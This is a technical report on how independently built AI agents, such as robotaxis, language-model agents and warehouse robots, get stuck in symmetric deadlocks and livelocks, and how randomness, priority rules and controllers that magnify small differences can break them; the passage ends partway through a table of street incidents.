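# Breaking symmetric standoffs between independently trained AI agents without a shared protocol

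## What is a symmetric standoff between AI agents?

In a symmetric standoff, two or more agents block one another because none has a reason to act differently from the rest. An agent is any AI system that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless taxi or a language-model program that edits code or books meetings. A standoff starts when one agent has to go first, or each has to take a different role, and nothing determines which agent does what. Engineers who control all the machines in a system can usually prevent this by giving them the same rules for taking turns. Agents from different companies, which now meet on public streets, often have no such rules in common.

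In October 2026 a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a short Chinese-language item that the technology outlet Kuai Keji posted on 凤凰网's user-upload platform. A taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came face to face with one from Amazon's Zoox, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. The bystander said the Waymo kept inching forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came back and reversed again without clearing the jam. It is unclear what the Zoox did.

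The evidence for this standoff is thin. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post from the day before, embeds a video of the face-off and reports that pedestrians shot it. Both accounts seem to rest on this clip. Neither reports how long the jam lasted, how it ended, or whether remote staff stepped in, and neither includes a comment from any of the three companies. The clip is still useful because it shows differently built agents, whereas most experiments on standoffs use copies of a single model.

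Kuai Keji attributes the jam to each company's software running independently, with no way to negotiate right of way with another brand's. The outlet inferred this from the video, and it is probably part of the explanation, but nobody can confirm it without the vehicles' logs. Its forecast that such jams will become more frequent is better supported. By its count, Austin is the only city in the world where three companies run robotaxi services at once, and the Cybercab had been open to the public there for less than two months when the clip appeared. The fleets are also growing. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that Tesla's service had more than 1,000 vehicles registered in Texas by late October.

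### Deadlock, livelock and two kinds of task

In a deadlock, every agent waits for another and nothing moves. Agents in a livelock keep acting, but their actions cancel out, so no one makes progress. 凤凰网 calls the Austin jam a deadlock, but if the filmer is right, it was closer to a livelock. A timer that checks for stationary vehicles will detect a deadlock but miss a livelock.

A rule meant to prevent deadlock can cause livelock. Imagine two identical cars at either end of a gap one car wide, each with the same rule: wait three seconds, then go, but stop if the other car moves. Both cars wait three seconds and start at the same time. Each detects the other moving and stops, and the count begins again. The three-second limit keeps the cars from waiting forever, but they will repeat this cycle until something from outside disturbs it.

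Those two cars are symmetric agents: they are in the same situation and choose in the same way, so swapping them would change nothing. The three vehicles in Austin were not strictly symmetric, because they had different bodies, sensors and software, and behaved differently. One car pressed forward while another backed away, which is roughly what a narrow street requires. It is unclear why this failed. The Zoox may have occupied the space that the Waymo needed, or the Cybercab may have returned too early. The Austin incident is a clear example of separately developed vehicles blocking each other, but it was symmetric only in the loose sense that no vehicle had an evident claim to go first.

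A splitting task, which game theorists call an anti-coordination task, succeeds only if the agents choose different actions. For example, two cars can get through a gap one car wide only if one goes while the other waits. A matching task succeeds only if the agents choose the same action. When two cars meet on a road wide enough for both, they pass safely if both keep right or both keep left.

Copies of one agent do the same thing unless something makes them diverge, so they tend to do well at tasks that require matching actions and badly at tasks that require different ones. Agents from different developers can fail at both. When they need to match, one may keep left while the other keeps right, and when they need to act differently, both may hold back at the gap.

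A convention, such as keeping right, is one of several equally good patterns of behaviour, and people follow it because they expect others to. A protocol is a procedure that all parties have agreed on in advance, such as a message format and the rule for answering it. A convention can arise without anyone proposing it, and newcomers can learn it by watching, but somebody has to write a protocol and everybody else has to adopt it, which is hard to arrange among competing companies.

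The splitting task on the street depends on a matching task, because the cars can reliably split only if they follow the same rule about who goes first at a gap. If both follow "the car heading uphill goes first", they split correctly. But if the uphill car follows that rule while the other car arrived first and follows "the car that arrived first goes first", they can both conclude that the gap is theirs.

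### The passing game

A small game models the core of the problem. Two vehicles reach the gap, and each chooses Go or Yield without seeing the other's choice. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 2 and the one that yields gets 1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both go, each gets −*c*, where *c* is positive. In each cell of the table, the first number is vehicle A's payoff and the second is vehicle B's.

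| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −*c*, −*c* | 2, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The size of *c* depends on where the agents meet. If both go at walking pace on a street lined with parked cars, they might lose a few seconds reversing. If both go at a blind crossing, they might collide.

Two of the four cells are good, and they are mirror images of each other. Each vehicle would rather go first, but going second is still better than both waiting (1 against 0). The vehicles therefore have a strong common interest in settling who goes first, and only a mild disagreement about the order. That disagreement is mostly not what causes the standoff. If each vehicle received 1.5 in both good cells, instead of 2 or 1, neither would care who went first, but the problem would remain because nothing in the table would give either vehicle a reason to prefer one good cell to the other.

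The game leaves out that real vehicles choose again every fraction of a second, see each other move, and sometimes meet in groups of three. Of these, repeated choice is easy to add. If both vehicles yield round after round, they are in a deadlock, and if both switch between Go and Yield in step, they are in a livelock.

Four remedies could bring the vehicles into one of the good cells:

- Randomness. Each vehicle in effect tosses a coin, so that sooner or later the two act differently. A common form is backoff, which means waiting a random time after a failed attempt before trying again.
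- A priority rule, which ranks agents by an observable feature and lets the higher-ranked one act first. "Uphill goes first" is a priority rule.
- Leader election, a procedure by which a group ends with exactly one member marked as leader and all members knowing it. The leader can then hand out the parts.
- A learned convention, which agents acquire in training or from repeated encounters.

### Conflicts of interest and breakdowns

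Many traffic jams look like standoffs but have other causes. One test is whether a stopped car would still be stuck if the other vehicle were gone. If so, it has broken down. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports on Waymos that blocked traffic in San Francisco because they had run out of charge, so a turn-taking rule would not have moved them.

A referee who names one agent to go first can settle the passing game more easily than a conflict of interest. In the passing game, the other agent has every reason to comply, because it gets 1 if it yields and −*c* if it goes anyway. But if the agents are competing for the last free charging bay, coming second is worth 0. The loser then gets no more from a ruling than from waiting forever, and it may well contest the ruling if a clash does little harm and contesting sometimes wins the bay. Randomness and priority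 rules help much less in this case, because the problem is mainly a conflict over who should win, rather than missing information about who goes first.

The boundary is blurry in practice. The passing game contains a small conflict because going first is worth more, and a developer could exploit this by building cars that never yield. A Waymo might inch forward because of a setting like that or just to get a better view, and the Austin video doesn't show which.

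Other standoffs result from driving errors. About a week after the three-company jam, a passenger in Austin posted a photo of what he called a "Robotaxi standoff". Alvarez reports that a Waymo had apparently turned into the wrong lane and stopped facing a Cybercab while a second Waymo waited behind. This standoff was not symmetric, because one vehicle was plainly in the wrong place.

### What "independently trained" adds

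Independently trained agents come from developers who used different data and objectives and had no chance to agree on anything beforehand. Each agent ends up with habits, such as how long it waits before creeping forward or how it responds when the car opposite backs away. Its developers may not have chosen these habits deliberately.

The differences begin with perception. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) notes that Tesla's system lacks the lidar (laser ranging) and radar that Waymo and others use. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a Waymo that builds a detailed 3D model of its surroundings from those sensors and a Cybercab that runs video from eight cameras through a neural network. Two such cars at the same gap may estimate its width slightly differently or disagree about which of them is closer to it. A rule such as "the closer car goes first" fails if each car calculates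 that it is closer.

Training partners matter too. Herger points out that robotaxis learned to cope with human drivers and are now meeting other robotaxis, whose behaviour is odd in different ways. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that human drivers use eye contact and gestures to sort out who goes first on a narrow street, and that the cars have no equivalent. Most people would take a reversing Cybercab as an offer to let them through. Another company's software would treat it as an offer only if something in its training linked reversing with giving way.

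Many AI agents learn by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play can produce smooth teamwork, but the agent's habits may work only with those copies. Working well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting is harder, and researchers call it zero-shot coordination.

Independent training can make a standoff harder to break, because an agent can't predict a stranger by asking what it would do itself, as it could with a copy. But differences between agents sometimes break the tie by luck. If one company's cars tend to go and another's tend to yield, a car from each will pass without trouble, while two of the first company's cars will block each other and two of the second's will both wait. Both designs would therefore look fine if tested only against each other and hopeless if tested only against copies of themselves.

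Independence is also a matter of degree. Language models from rival companies learn from overlapping text, and their developers use similar methods. Two such models may behave similarly enough to fail in the same way at the same time, as copies of one model do, without either developer knowing it.

### What the agents may still share

Having no common protocol does not mean having nothing in common. From least to most, agents may share the following.

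1. The physical scene. Every vehicle in Austin could detect the parked cars, the gap and the other vehicles, within the limits of its sensors. A slope or a passing place might single out one vehicle as the natural one to move.

2. Public law and culture. Developers can all read the same traffic code. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles in 2017 and that further state rules would take effect in May 2026, so the companies in Austin answer to the state's rules and not to a separate set from the city. A code settles a standoff only where it ranks the vehicles in the case at hand. Culture can fill some of the gaps through focal points, options that stand out to everyone and so attract choices without communication.

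3. Visible identities. A brand, a number plate or a username lets agents tell one another apart. The Austin vehicles had this in abundance, since nobody could mistake a Jaguar for a Zoox. They still jammed, which fits the earlier point about rules: a visible difference helps only if all parties use it in the same way.

4. A message channel. Agents that can exchange messages can make offers and accept them. They can also send "after you" at the same moment and be no further on. According to 凤凰网, the Austin vehicles could not communicate with other brands at all.

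5. A full protocol. Here the parties have settled both the messages and the rule for answering them before they meet. Vehicles from one company are the obvious candidates, since a single developer can write whatever procedure it likes. Even that opportunity is no guarantee: Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes three Waymos in an apparent standoff on a dead-end street in San Francisco, which ended only when an employee arrived.

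## Why can agents that reason alike not reason their way out?

The three Waymos on the dead-end street in San Francisco presumably ran the same software, so each could in principle have worked out exactly what the other two would do. But however well such agents reason, they can't solve a splitting task unless something outside their reasoning makes them differ.

### Identical agents stay identical

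Take two copies of one agent, at either end of a gap one car wide. Suppose they are deterministic, meaning that the same internal state and the same observation always lead to the same action. Suppose also that they start in the same state, act at the same moments and see the same thing, namely a gap with a car on the far side. Then:

1. At the first moment, both agents have the same state and the same observation.
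2. They follow the same rule, so they take the same action and enter the same next state.
3. Because both did the same thing, the scene still looks the same from either end, and their next observations match too.
4. One moment later, both are back at step 1.

The agents therefore act alike forever. They may both go, both yield, or switch between the two in step, but one will never go while the other yields. A smarter rule doesn't help, because the rule that maps state and observation to action already includes all of an agent's memory and deliberation. Messages don't help either, since identical agents send identical messages at the same time.

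In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of copies of a language model under nearly these conditions. With identical prompts and random sampling switched off, the pairs completed 0.7% of runs in a splitting task and 100% in a matching task.

### What Angluin proved

Dana Angluin turned this kind of argument into a theorem about leader election in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980). The theorem applies to anonymous networks, whose processors have no names or serial numbers. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues state it exactly in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*. One network covers a smaller one if its nodes map onto the smaller network's nodes so that every node has the same immediate surroundings as the node it maps to. For example, a ring of eight nodes covers a ring of four. No deterministic procedure can elect a leader in a network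 that covers a smaller one, so none works in a ring with a composite number of nodes.

Itai and Rodeh retell the argument for a ring of four processors in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors opposite each other are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. The procedure therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes.

People often quote the theorem more broadly than this. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, credits Angluin with ruling out election in any ring whose members lack distinct identities, because all of them are in the same state at every step. That is right if the processors act in step. Boldi and colleagues point out that if only one acts at a time, rings of prime length can elect a leader, and so can two linked processors. The two-processor case is the closest this theory comes to two cars at a gap. Election is possible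 in these cases because whatever picks the next processor to act has already broken the tie.

Real cars never start at exactly the same instant, but a head start helps only if the other car notices it before it sets off itself. Suppose each car needs half a second to detect movement, and one sets off a fifth of a second before the other. Both will be moving before either detects the other, and if their rule is to stop when the other car moves, both will stop. The lead has to be longer than the detection time, and the rule has to make the later car wait while the earlier one carries on.

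An engineer can design a rule to magnify small differences. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, give each agent a numerical "opinion" about which joint outcome to aim for, and the agent updates it as it watches the other. Above a critical level of attention, the opinions become unstable, and a slight difference between the agents tips the pair towards one outcome. They show that two agents running the same strategy can take different roles. This is consistent with the proof, because perfectly identical agents in identical positions would still stay deadlocked.

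### The passing game with a coin

Randomness is the other way out for copies. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) prove that agents sharing one policy cannot get the best payoff without randomness in games that reward different choices. Such agents can succeed by exchanging random bits in a single round of messages.

In the passing game, a vehicle gets 2 for going alone, 1 for letting the other go, 0 if both yield and −*c* if both go. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The two good outcomes, in which one vehicle goes and the other yields, are both equilibria, but symmetric agents have no means of picking one. In a third equilibrium, each vehicle goes with the same probability *p*.

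To find *p*, look at the game from one vehicle's side when the other goes with probability *p*:

- Going earns 2(1 − *p*) − *cp*.
- Yielding earns *p*, because it pays 1 when the other vehicle goes and 0 when it doesn't.

A vehicle is willing to choose at random only if going and waiting have the same expected payoff. Setting the payoff from going, 2(1 − *p*) − *cp*, equal to the payoff from waiting, *p*, gives *p* = 2/(3 + *c*). The vehicles pass when exactly one goes, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

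| Cost of a clash, *c* | Chance that each goes, *p* | They pass | Both wait | Both go | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 37.5% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 16% | 83% | 1% | 0.087 |

These figures are for a single round. The chance of passing is at most 50% for any value of *c*, and as the penalty for a clash rises, the vehicles fail mostly because both wait. The last column shows how much they lose because no one tells them which goes first. A vehicle told to go second would get 1, at least twice its average in any row.

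### More agents and more options

Choosing different targets gets harder as the group grows. Suppose *N* agents each draw one of *K* targets independently from the same distribution. Yuan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability that they all choose differently.

With two agents, the chance of a collision is the sum of the squared probabilities of the targets. That sum is smallest when all targets are equally likely, and it then equals 1/*K*. An even spread is also best for larger groups, so it is enough to count that case. The first agent can take any target. The second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids the two already chosen with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. The chance that all the choices differ is therefore at most

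(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

For two agents and eight targets the limit is 87.5%, but for five agents and five targets it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 3.84%. The limit also falls when the task has several steps. If two agents have to clear eight targets in four steps without a collision, it is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. For two agents with two options, such as Go and Yield, the limit is 50%, the same as in the passing game.

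Matching has no such limit, because agents that always choose the same target match every time. The limit on choosing different targets holds for any model, prompt and amount of sampling randomness. It applies to copies in identical positions, and to agents from different developers if they happen to choose with the same probabilities.

### Predicting a copy

An agent can't escape the standoff by predicting the other's choice and doing the opposite if both reason the same way. Suppose car A predicts that car B will yield, so it decides to go. B has likewise predicted that A will yield and decided to go. A can foresee this and switch to yielding, but so can B. Each further level of foresight flips both decisions, so the cars choose the same action no matter how many levels they reason through.

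No answer in this regress is stable. If my copy will do whatever I do, deciding to go means the copy will go too, so I should yield. But if I decide to yield, the copy will also yield, so I should go. In a matching task, the best reply to an action is the same action, so the prediction confirms the choice and the regress ends immediately. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that copies of a language model made correct predictions over 90% of the time in a matching task but only about 30% of the time in a splitting task.

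Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) illustrates the problem with two concerts that take place on the same evening. You can't bear to miss the first, and you would love a report on the second from your friend Jane, because she hears music just as you do. But because she shares your taste, she will go to the first concert too. If her taste were different enough to send her to the second, you would have less reason to trust her report.

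### When thinking alike helps

Hofstadter also made the best case for what agents can achieve by recognising that they are alike. In what he called superrationality, if reasoners know they all face the same problem and will all reason correctly, they conclude that they will all reach the same answer. Each can then ask which answer would be best if everyone gave it.

His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. He invited twenty friends to play it once for money, each against all the others. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19, so a superrational player cooperates. Fourteen of the twenty defected. The argument works only if the players are alike and rely on one another to see that they are, and his friends evidently didn't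 meet that condition. Copies of a program that know they are copies come much closer to meeting it.

Superrational reasoning therefore works in matching tasks whenever one shared answer is better than the others, but it can fail badly in splitting tasks. Two superrational cars at the gap would compare "both go", which has a payoff of −*c*, with "both yield", which has a payoff of 0. Both would yield because that is the better of the two outcomes, and they would remain deadlocked.

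Hofstadter saw this difficulty and allowed his reasoners to use dice. In his "Platonia dilemma", an oil trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people, who may not contact one another. The prize goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one person does. Nobody wins if everyone sends one or everyone stays silent. The best shared plan is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on one particular number. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, falling towards 37% in larger groups, so even ideal reasoners who agree on the plan lose the money more often than not.

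In the passing game, the same calculation gives a slightly better result than the equilibrium. If both cars use the *p* that is best for both, each goes with probability 3/(2(3 + *c*)), which is 0.375 when *c* = 1. Each then averages 0.56 instead of 0.50 because they clash less often, but they pass in only 47% of rounds instead of 50%.

Experiments with language models show roughly the divide the theory predicts. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models only that the other player was running the same model, then had the copies play single-round games without communication. They scored the copies on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games that reward joint cooperation. In the splitting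 game, it and several other open-weight models scored below −0.5.

Two larger hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the games. Copies that draw from one distribution over two actions can't choose different actions more than half the time. If a pair of copies did much better than that, something must have distinguished them, most likely the procedure, which queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. A model that uses those names to assign the parts is following a priority rule and no longer depends on reasoning about its likeness to the other player.

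### Do differences in training break the tie?

The impossibility applies to agents that are alike, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover agents from different developers. But their differences help only if they lead the agents to take different roles.

Suppose that in each round one car goes with probability *p* and a car from another company goes with probability *q*. The standoff ends when exactly one of them goes, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If both are cautious and go 10% of the time, that happens in 18% of rounds. If one goes 5% of the time and the other three times as often, at 15%, the chance rises only to 18.5%. Two equally cautious cars can still both wait, even if they differ in everything else, including sensors, software and reasons for hesitating.

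The chance of passing exceeds 50% only if one car goes more than half the time and the other yields more than half the time. For example, a car that goes 90% of the time and one that goes 10% of the time pass in 82% of rounds. Developers who train their cars separately can't ensure that an aggressive fleet meets a timid one, and they share a reason to avoid this pairing, since none of them wants to put the aggressive car on the road.

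Yuan and colleagues proved a more general version. Two agents can be certain of choosing differently only if their distributions don't overlap, meaning that no option has a positive probability for both. They can be certain of choosing alike only if the distributions are identical. Differences in training can therefore help agents choose differently, but any difference between their habits makes choosing alike less reliable, even if it is too small to make choosing differently reliable.

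Some of the experiments paired different language models on a splitting task, with both agents using the same reasoning method. In nine of twelve comparisons, the mixed pair did better than either model paired with its own copy, though never by more than 18 percentage points. In the other three, it did worse than the better of the two same-model pairs. Training differences evidently weaken the symmetry, but not reliably. The agents were also labeled Leader and Follower, which gave the mixed pairs a cue that agents without assigned roles would lack.

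A difference is also useless if the agents can't detect it. Boldi and colleagues give an example of a network with one node in a unique position, which an outsider could pick out from a drawing. But no procedure can elect a leader there, because the nodes can't learn from their neighbours which of them is in that position. Similarly, one robotaxi may have yielded in 80% of such encounters and another in none, but neither can act on that difference unless they can observe it.

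Qi and colleagues distinguish failures between identical agents from failures between different ones. In their example, two robots stand midway between two charging bays and must take different ones. Identical robots head for the same bay because they decide alike. Different robots may split up, but they may also pick the same bay, each for its own reasons. An agent that meets a stranger doesn't know which case it is in.

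### Options without common names

Strangers can also get stuck even if they don't reason alike, because they may not share labels for their options or for themselves. To plan "I take the left bay and you take the right one", both robots need to mean the same bay by "left" and the same robot by "I". *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyses players who have identical preferences but don't know how their partners will respond when several outcomes are equally good. That uncertainty limits how well they can coordinate their choices. If two options don't differ in any way both players would recognise, a player has no basis for favouring the one its partner will favour, so it can only treat both options alike.

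*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) considers agents with no prior preference between two actions. When they choose once and without communication, the only equilibrium that treats both actions alike is for each agent to toss a fair coin. Two agents then succeed half the time, whether they need to choose the same action or different ones.

The same restriction applies to the roles in a standoff. "The first agent goes and the second yields" isn't a usable plan until both agents know who is first. Number plates would settle it if both cars ranked them the same way, and so would the directions the cars were facing. If the two robots at the charging bays faced each other, the single rule "take the bay on your left" would send them to different bays.

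When the agents share no such label, they have to create one. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, showed that players who meet repeatedly can do this by choosing at random until their choices differ, then following a rule that uses that difference to assign their later roles. They also have to agree on the rule. One player may expect whoever went first to go first again, while the other expects them to take turns.

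## How do robots and robotaxis get stuck?

Real robots take up space and must steer as well as choose between Go and Yield, so they can get stuck in ways the passing game doesn't model.

### The four conditions for deadlock

Operating systems ran into deadlock long before delivery robots did, because their programs have to share disks, files and memory. In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. They pointed out that cars can meet them too, since a car occupies one stretch of road while it waits for the next. Here is how the conditions apply to two robots that have met head on in a corridor one robot wide:

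1. Mutual exclusion: only one user can have a resource at a time. Two robots can't stand on the same stretch of floor.
2. Wait for: each user keeps what it has while it waits for more. Each robot stays on its own stretch of floor until the next one is free.
3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource away by force. No one lifts either robot out, and nothing makes either of them back up.
4. Circular wait: each user is waiting for something that the next one holds. The westbound robot needs the floor under the eastbound robot, and the eastbound robot needs the floor under the westbound one.

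Removing any one of the four conditions prevents the deadlock. Two robots can never occupy the same patch of floor, so that condition has to stay, but Coffman and colleagues describe ways to remove the other three, and all of them can be adapted to the corridor. A robot could claim the whole corridor before it enters, although most of the floor would go unused while it crosses. A robot that can't claim the next stretch could back out and try again. Or the operator could number the stretches from west to east and let robots claim them only in rising order, which makes the corridor one-way.

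All of these work better inside a computer, where the operating system can grant requests one at a time. Robots from two companies have no shared system to do this. If both back out of the corridor and re-enter at the same moment, their deadlock becomes a livelock.

The four conditions apply equally to copies and to differently built robots, but they don't cover the standoff in the passing game. If both robots stop outside an empty corridor and each waits for the other to enter, neither holds the floor that the other needs next. Coffman and colleagues detect deadlocks by drawing a graph of who holds what and who has requested what, then looking for a closed loop. This standoff produces no loop, so a fleet manager relying on their method would miss it.

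### Swerving and returning in step

Robots can also fail to settle which one moves aside when there is plenty of room. Many motion planners use the velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would lead a robot into a collision if the other object kept its current velocity. In every planning cycle, the robot picks a velocity outside that set, usually the one that points most directly at its goal. This works well around objects that don't react. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) showed that when two robots both do this, they can oscillate, repeatedly swerving aside and then turning back toward each other.

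Suppose two robots are driving straight at each other, and they will just miss if they move apart sideways at 0.4 metres per second.

1. Each robot's planner assumes that the other will carry straight on, so each robot swerves at the full 0.4 metres per second.
2. They are now moving apart at 0.8 metres per second, twice what they need.
3. Each planner registers that the other robot is swerving by enough on its own. The straight path is clear again and leads more directly to the goal, so the robot returns to it.
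4. Both robots have returned at once, which puts them back on a collision course at step 1.

Either robot could safely return alone, so the failure comes from both returning. It happens even if the robots swerve to compatible sides. In an open hall they may still get past each other after some weaving, but they have less time to do so as the gap closes.

In the 2008 paper, each robot makes half the correction by taking the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot swerves at 0.2 metres per second, and together they reach the 0.4 they need. If one returned to the straight path, only 0.2 would be left and they would collide, so neither planner finds the old path clear. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that this stops the oscillation and simulated hundreds of similar agents moving through dense crowds.

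The proof assumes that the other robot makes the same calculation. If one robot does half the swerving and an unfamiliar robot does none, the first correction is only half of what they need, and the robot that swerved has to make up the rest as the two get closer. The method also allows unequal shares, such as 30% and 70%, but they have to add up to 100%, and developers who have never spoken to each other can't count on that.

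Snape, van den Berg and colleagues found a further problem with the remedy in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*. The remedy guarantees that both robots choose compatible sides only if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. But robots have to favour velocities that take them towards their goals, and a third robot may block the closest option. One robot may then try to pass on the left while the other tries to pass on the right, and they keep getting in each other's way, which roboticists call a reciprocal dance. Snape and colleagues showed that in extreme cases it can go on forever. In this report's terms, the dance is a livelock in a matching task, whereas the swerve-and-return cycle is closer to a splitting task.

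The fix is to make a robot that tries to pass on the wrong side do all of the avoiding, while a robot on the correct side does only half. It worked on small iRobot Create robots tracked by an overhead camera. The robots did not communicate, but again they all ran the same method.

Two pedestrians who end up in a reciprocal dance lose a second or two. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, points out that vehicles can't change course as quickly as people, so the same dance can end in a crash.

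### Stopping at the safety margin

Other robots get stuck because a safety rule brings them to a halt. The clearest analysis is by Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*. Each of their robots has a simple controller that drives it straight towards its goal, plus a safety rule called a control barrier function. If *D* is the distance between two robots and *D*ₛ is the smallest safe distance, the rule tracks the quantity

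*h* = *D*² − *D*ₛ²

and requires that *h* never falls faster than *γh*, where *γ* is a setting. The robots may approach quickly while they are far apart, but they have to slow down as the margin runs out. At every moment, each robot takes the permitted velocity that is closest to the one its simple controller asks for.

Now put two robots and their goals on one straight line, with each robot's goal on the far side of the other robot.

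1. While they are far apart, the safety rule has no effect and both drive straight ahead.
2. The rule starts to slow one robot. This is the one that is driving harder, because its controller is more aggressive or its goal is further away.
3. The rule then slows the other robot too. From here on, the gap closes at a speed of *γ*(*D*² − *D*ₛ²)/(2*D*).
4. The gap shrinks to *D*ₛ and both robots come to rest, short of their goals.

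With a safe distance of 1 metre and *γ* set to 1 per second, the closing speed in step 3 is 0.75 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart. It drops to about 0.1 at 1.1 metres and 0.01 at 1.01 metres.

On an open floor, the robots could still sidestep safely at this point, but they stop because each controller picks the permitted velocity closest to driving straight ahead. Driving forward is forbidden, and standing still is closer to it than moving left or right is. In a corridor, the walls also block the sidestep, so the robots can only stop or reverse.

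*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes the same state as a balance of forces. The goal pulls each robot forward, the safety rule pushes it back, and the two cancel. To break the deadlock, the robots circle each other at the safe distance until they have swapped places. This works only if both run the same escape routine.

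The proof for two robots holds whatever the strength of each robot's controller, so making one robot more aggressive changes which one slows down first but doesn't prevent the deadlock. The result covers robots that aren't identical, but not separately developed ones, because both use the same algorithm with different settings.

Such deadlocks are probably rare on an open floor. The 2019 paper proves that the deadlocked positions for two robots have measure zero, so a randomly chosen position has zero probability of being one of them. A small nudge can therefore free the robots, but they may stall again. When Grover and colleagues tested small wheeled Khepera robots, they saw deadlock only if the robots started out perfectly aligned. This was so hard to arrange that they began the experiment as if the deadlock had already happened. In the later paper, though, three Khepera robots did stall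 under this kind of controller, and somebody had to step in. Larger groups also have more distinct deadlock arrangements, with one for two robots, four for three and 18 for four.

### Doorways, corridors and warehouses

Narrow spaces are harder because a small sideways move doesn't help when a wall is in the way. In their survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that standard navigation methods do poorly in doorways, hallways and corridor crossings, and they count this among the unsolved problems of last-mile delivery.

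Robots that have learned by trial and error to avoid one another can still get stuck, because at a bottleneck such as a doorway their mutual avoidance can bring them all to a standstill. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects these standstills and hands the affected robots to a planner, which works out a joint route for them. The system checks the robots' speeds and whether each robot has reached its next waypoint within a set time. The waypoint check can catch a livelock as well as a deadlock. All the robots ran the same policy, and "zero-shot" in the title refers to unfamiliar floor plans, not unfamiliar partners.

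Other researchers try to settle the order before the robots reach the bottleneck. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which robots adjust their speeds slightly on the way to a doorway so that one arrives first. The method uses no central computer unless the robots' speeds are exactly equal, in which case a central auction decides the order. This exception is consistent with the impossibility proof for identical agents, since the method needs outside help to break an exact tie.

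*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. In this method, each robot speeds up if it is on course to reach the crossing point first and slows down if it is not, and it responds more strongly as the conflict becomes more serious. A small difference in arrival times therefore grows until one robot is clearly ahead. In all 250 simulated runs, 50 at each of five group sizes from four to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal without breaching the safe distance. All the comparison methods did worse.

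They also tried the controller on six real robots. They shifted each robot's starting position by no more than 2.5 centimetres between two trials, and one robot crossed first in one trial and last in the other. Differences this small were enough to break the tie, which suggests that exact symmetry is a minor worry for physical robots if the controller magnifies differences instead of cancelling them.

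The guarantees don't cover the two robots in the corridor because they exclude head-on encounters, which Sinhmar and colleagues leave to a separate route planner. The guarantees also require every robot to use this controller. The researchers simulated identical robots and left crowds that mix different controllers to future work.

Warehouse operators have an easier task, since they usually choose the software for the whole fleet. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study identical warehouse robots whose corridors cross. A central controller holds a table of which robot should tend to yield to which. These preferences slow one robot before the safety rule takes effect, and the paper gives conditions on the table that rule out deadlock. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, which don't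 measure how often working warehouse fleets jam.

### Incidents on streets and pavements

Field reports involve real machines in real places, but a video rarely shows why a machine stopped. None of the five incidents graded in the table is a clear case of a symmetric standoff.

| Incident | Machines | Evidence | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Waymos, San Francisco, December 2025 | One company | Good: videos and a company statement | Contact between two cars |
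| Waymos in a power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | One company | Good: images and a company statement | Shortage of remote help |
| Cybercab between two Waymos, Austin, November 2026 | Two companies | Fair: one passenger's posts and photos | Driving error |
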